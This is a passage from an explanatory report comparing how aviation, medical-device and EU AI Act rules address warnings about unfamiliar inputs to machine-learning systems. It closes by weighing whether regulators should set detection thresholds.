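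A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, Europe's standards body for aviation electronics, may eventually give engineers more detailed instructions. Its planned standard, ARP6983/ED-324, sets out a development process for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. The first version concentrates on models that are trained and then frozen. The committee was still drafting it in 2025. The standard would be voluntary, but manufacturers normally follow such standards once a regulator accepts them as a way to comply. Because it covers the development process, it is more likely to require manufacturers to justify a threshold than to specify one.

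### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft covers a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after release. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, consists of recommendations that do not bind manufacturers.

The draft recommends using the labelling to tell users that the device uses AI, what inputs it needs, what its output means, how well it performed in testing and what its known limitations are. This would help a hospital discover before buying that a classifier had not been trained on images from the hospital's type of scanner. A printed limitation is a weak substitute for a flag, though, because the radiologist has to remember it when an unusual scan arrives, and the manufacturer can only list limitations it knows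 about.

The draft encourages manufacturers to plan how they will detect changes in incoming data and performance after release. It does not set a rate at which a device must recognise unfamiliar images. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports that the FDA has since asked industry for its views on monitoring. The article also describes a proposal by researchers in Dresden and Oxford to build mandatory feedback collection into the screens of AI-based health tools. Such feedback could be especially useful for checking an OOD detector's flags, because the clinician is already looking at the images.

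Some kinds of device are subject to binding rules. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it created a category for retinal diagnostic software, with conditions that later products in the category must also meet. The manufacturer must document how the camera hardware affects performance, state minimum specifications for it, and provide training on taking good pictures. The labelling must warn about factors that affect image quality. These are sensible precautions against the failures seen in screening clinics, but they concern poor images and unsuitable cameras. They do not require the software to flag a sharp image that is unlike its training data, and they do not limit how often it may refuse to assess an image.

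Regulators from several countries are also working on a common approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has separate parts on human oversight, monitoring in operation and real-world performance. Its recommendations would be binding only where a national regulator adopted them.

### The EU's AI Act

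The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Three of its articles matter most for warnings:

- Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's limitations, its expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes noticing anomalies, resisting the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregarding its output.
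- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, with as much resilience as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it.

None of them mentions out-of-distribution inputs. A provider could reasonably argue that it meets Articles 14 and 15 by using a good OOD detector, since a person cannot easily notice an anomaly when the software reports high confidence. But it could also try to comply through user training, instructions and a second reader. The Act comes closest to setting a number in Article 9, which requires providers to test their systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. The provider chooses these metrics and thresholds, which only have to suit the system's purpose.

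Under Article 13, the instructions go to the "deployer", the organisation or person using the system under its own authority, which in a hospital will often be the hospital itself. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), distinguishes the deployer from the "user" in medical device law, who is the health professional or layperson operating the device. A hospital could therefore receive a full description of the system's weaknesses without the nurse operating the camera seeing any of it.

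### When the AI Act applies, and to which products

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties. This amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The second date applies to most diagnostic software. The recitals give the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the changes. Those standards were supposed to show providers how to comply, and they are the most likely source of specific numbers for the Act's general requirements.

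Cars and aircraft are in a separate list, Section B of the Act's first annex, so Articles 13, 14 and 15 do not apply to them directly. EU lawmakers have to take the requirements into account when they write new vehicle and aviation rules, and for aviation NPA 2025-07 is the first step. A car maker therefore gains no new duty to warn drivers in August 2028 unless vehicle law has changed by then. The omnibus lets member states permit trials of AI-enabled vehicles and aircraft in real conditions to check the systems against the Act's requirements.

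Medical devices are in Section A, so the AI Act applies directly to those that need assessment by an independent body. MDCG explains that the Act applies alongside medical device law, which covers the risks of software but does not explicitly address those specific to AI. The omnibus gives the European Commission until August 2027 to specify where device law already provides equal protection, and allows it to limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B, which would end the Act's direct application to them.

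The omnibus also clarifies when a detector counts as a "safety component", which can make it high-risk. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people. An OOD detector that warns about unreliable output seems to qualify under the first test. Under the second, a system whose malfunction could hurt somebody qualifies even if it is called a convenience feature.

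### The instruments side by side

The table gives the position in late 2026. "Limits of use" means declared conditions such as weather or type of scanner.

| Instrument | Binding? | Unfamiliar inputs or limits of use? | Number that bears on a warning | What the user must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No | Unknown hazardous scenarios | None | Measures against foreseeable misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No, and due for revision | AI errors in general | None | Guidance on safe operation |
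| ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 | No | Mainly limits of use | None | What the safety argument calls for |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, where applied | Limits of use, including reduced detection range | 4 and 10 seconds, and 46 metres | A takeover request by sight and by sound or touch |
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes, where applied | Limits of use | About 5 seconds of driver inattention | That the system has detected a crossed boundary |
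| US standard on emergency braking | Not until 2029 | Malfunctions, including obstructed sensors | None for detection | That the system has detected a malfunction |
| UN texts on driverless cars | Not yet | Limits of use | None for detection | Depends on whether anyone on board can drive |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | No, but usable in certification projects | Both, through range and distribution | None for detection | Unsafe operating conditions, in time to act |
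| EASA Proposed Issue 3 and NPA 2025-07 | No, proposals | Both | Hazard rates per hour | Limitations, and alerts where a person supervises |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | No | Limits of use, as part of development | None for detection | Not its main subject |
| FDA draft guidance of 2025 | No | Known limitations and changes in data | None | Inputs, performance and limitations, in the labelling |
| US rule on retinal software | Yes | Image quality and camera type | None | Factors that affect image quality |
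| EU AI Act | Yes, for diagnostic software from August 2028 | Anomalies and limitations in general | None, as providers define thresholds | Limitations and expected accuracy, in the instructions |

Duties are most precise where regulators can test them by measuring time or distance. An inspector can trigger a takeover request and time the vibration. To test a miss rate, the inspector would have to choose which unfamiliar inputs to present, and the result would depend on that choice. EASA comes closest to naming the problem of unfamiliar inputs, and UN Regulation 157 is the most exact about the response, but no instrument combines the two.

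### Should regulators set the numbers?

There are good reasons to leave the threshold to developers. The acceptable miss rate depends on how often a system encounters unfamiliar inputs and on what else would prevent harm. A single legal limit would be too strict for a car with an independent second sensor or too lax for one without it, and might discourage manufacturers from adding the sensor.

A limit on miss rates also needs a test, because the rates vary so much between sets of images that a rule allowing 5% would pass or fail every detector depending on the images chosen. If the regulator published its test images, developers would tune their detectors to them, and Lee and Kang's results suggest that such tuning can make a detector worse at finding anything else. A secret test avoids this, but honest developers would find it hard to prepare for. Any limit may also become outdated, given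 that ISO already plans to revise its 2024 document.

However, developers are under pressure to choose thresholds that limit false alarms, because drivers complain about those, while most misses go unnoticed. The same pressure was behind Uber's braking delay. Products can also differ widely when each company decides for itself. In the London comparison of retinal screening software, one system gave a negative result for far more of the ungradable visits than another did.

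Outsiders can rarely check these choices. Tesla's answers on reduced visibility are largely confidential, and a hospital comparing two products may find accuracy figures that leave out every image the product refused to analyze. If only the developer knows a threshold, outsiders cannot challenge it until it has contributed to an accident, and even then the regulator may spend years obtaining it.

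The arguments against a universal miss rate are convincing, but they do not justify secrecy or having no limit at all. Regulators could set requirements for named hazards and leave the method open, as Regulation 157 does with its 46 metres. For example, testers might drive a car into artificial fog of standard densities and measure how often and how early it alerts the driver. The manufacturer would also report false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, because a system that always warns would pass the fog test. Makers of retinal software would similarly publish the share of ungradable images that receive a normal result, alongside the share of gradable images that the software refuses.

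This would make duties exact for fog, glare, dust and blurred photographs, which account for much of the harm described so far. It would help less with objects and conditions that nobody has listed. For those, an inspector could withhold one type of hazard until the final test and check whether the detector flags it. Passing would be evidence that the detector can flag that hazard, but only weak evidence about other unlisted hazards.
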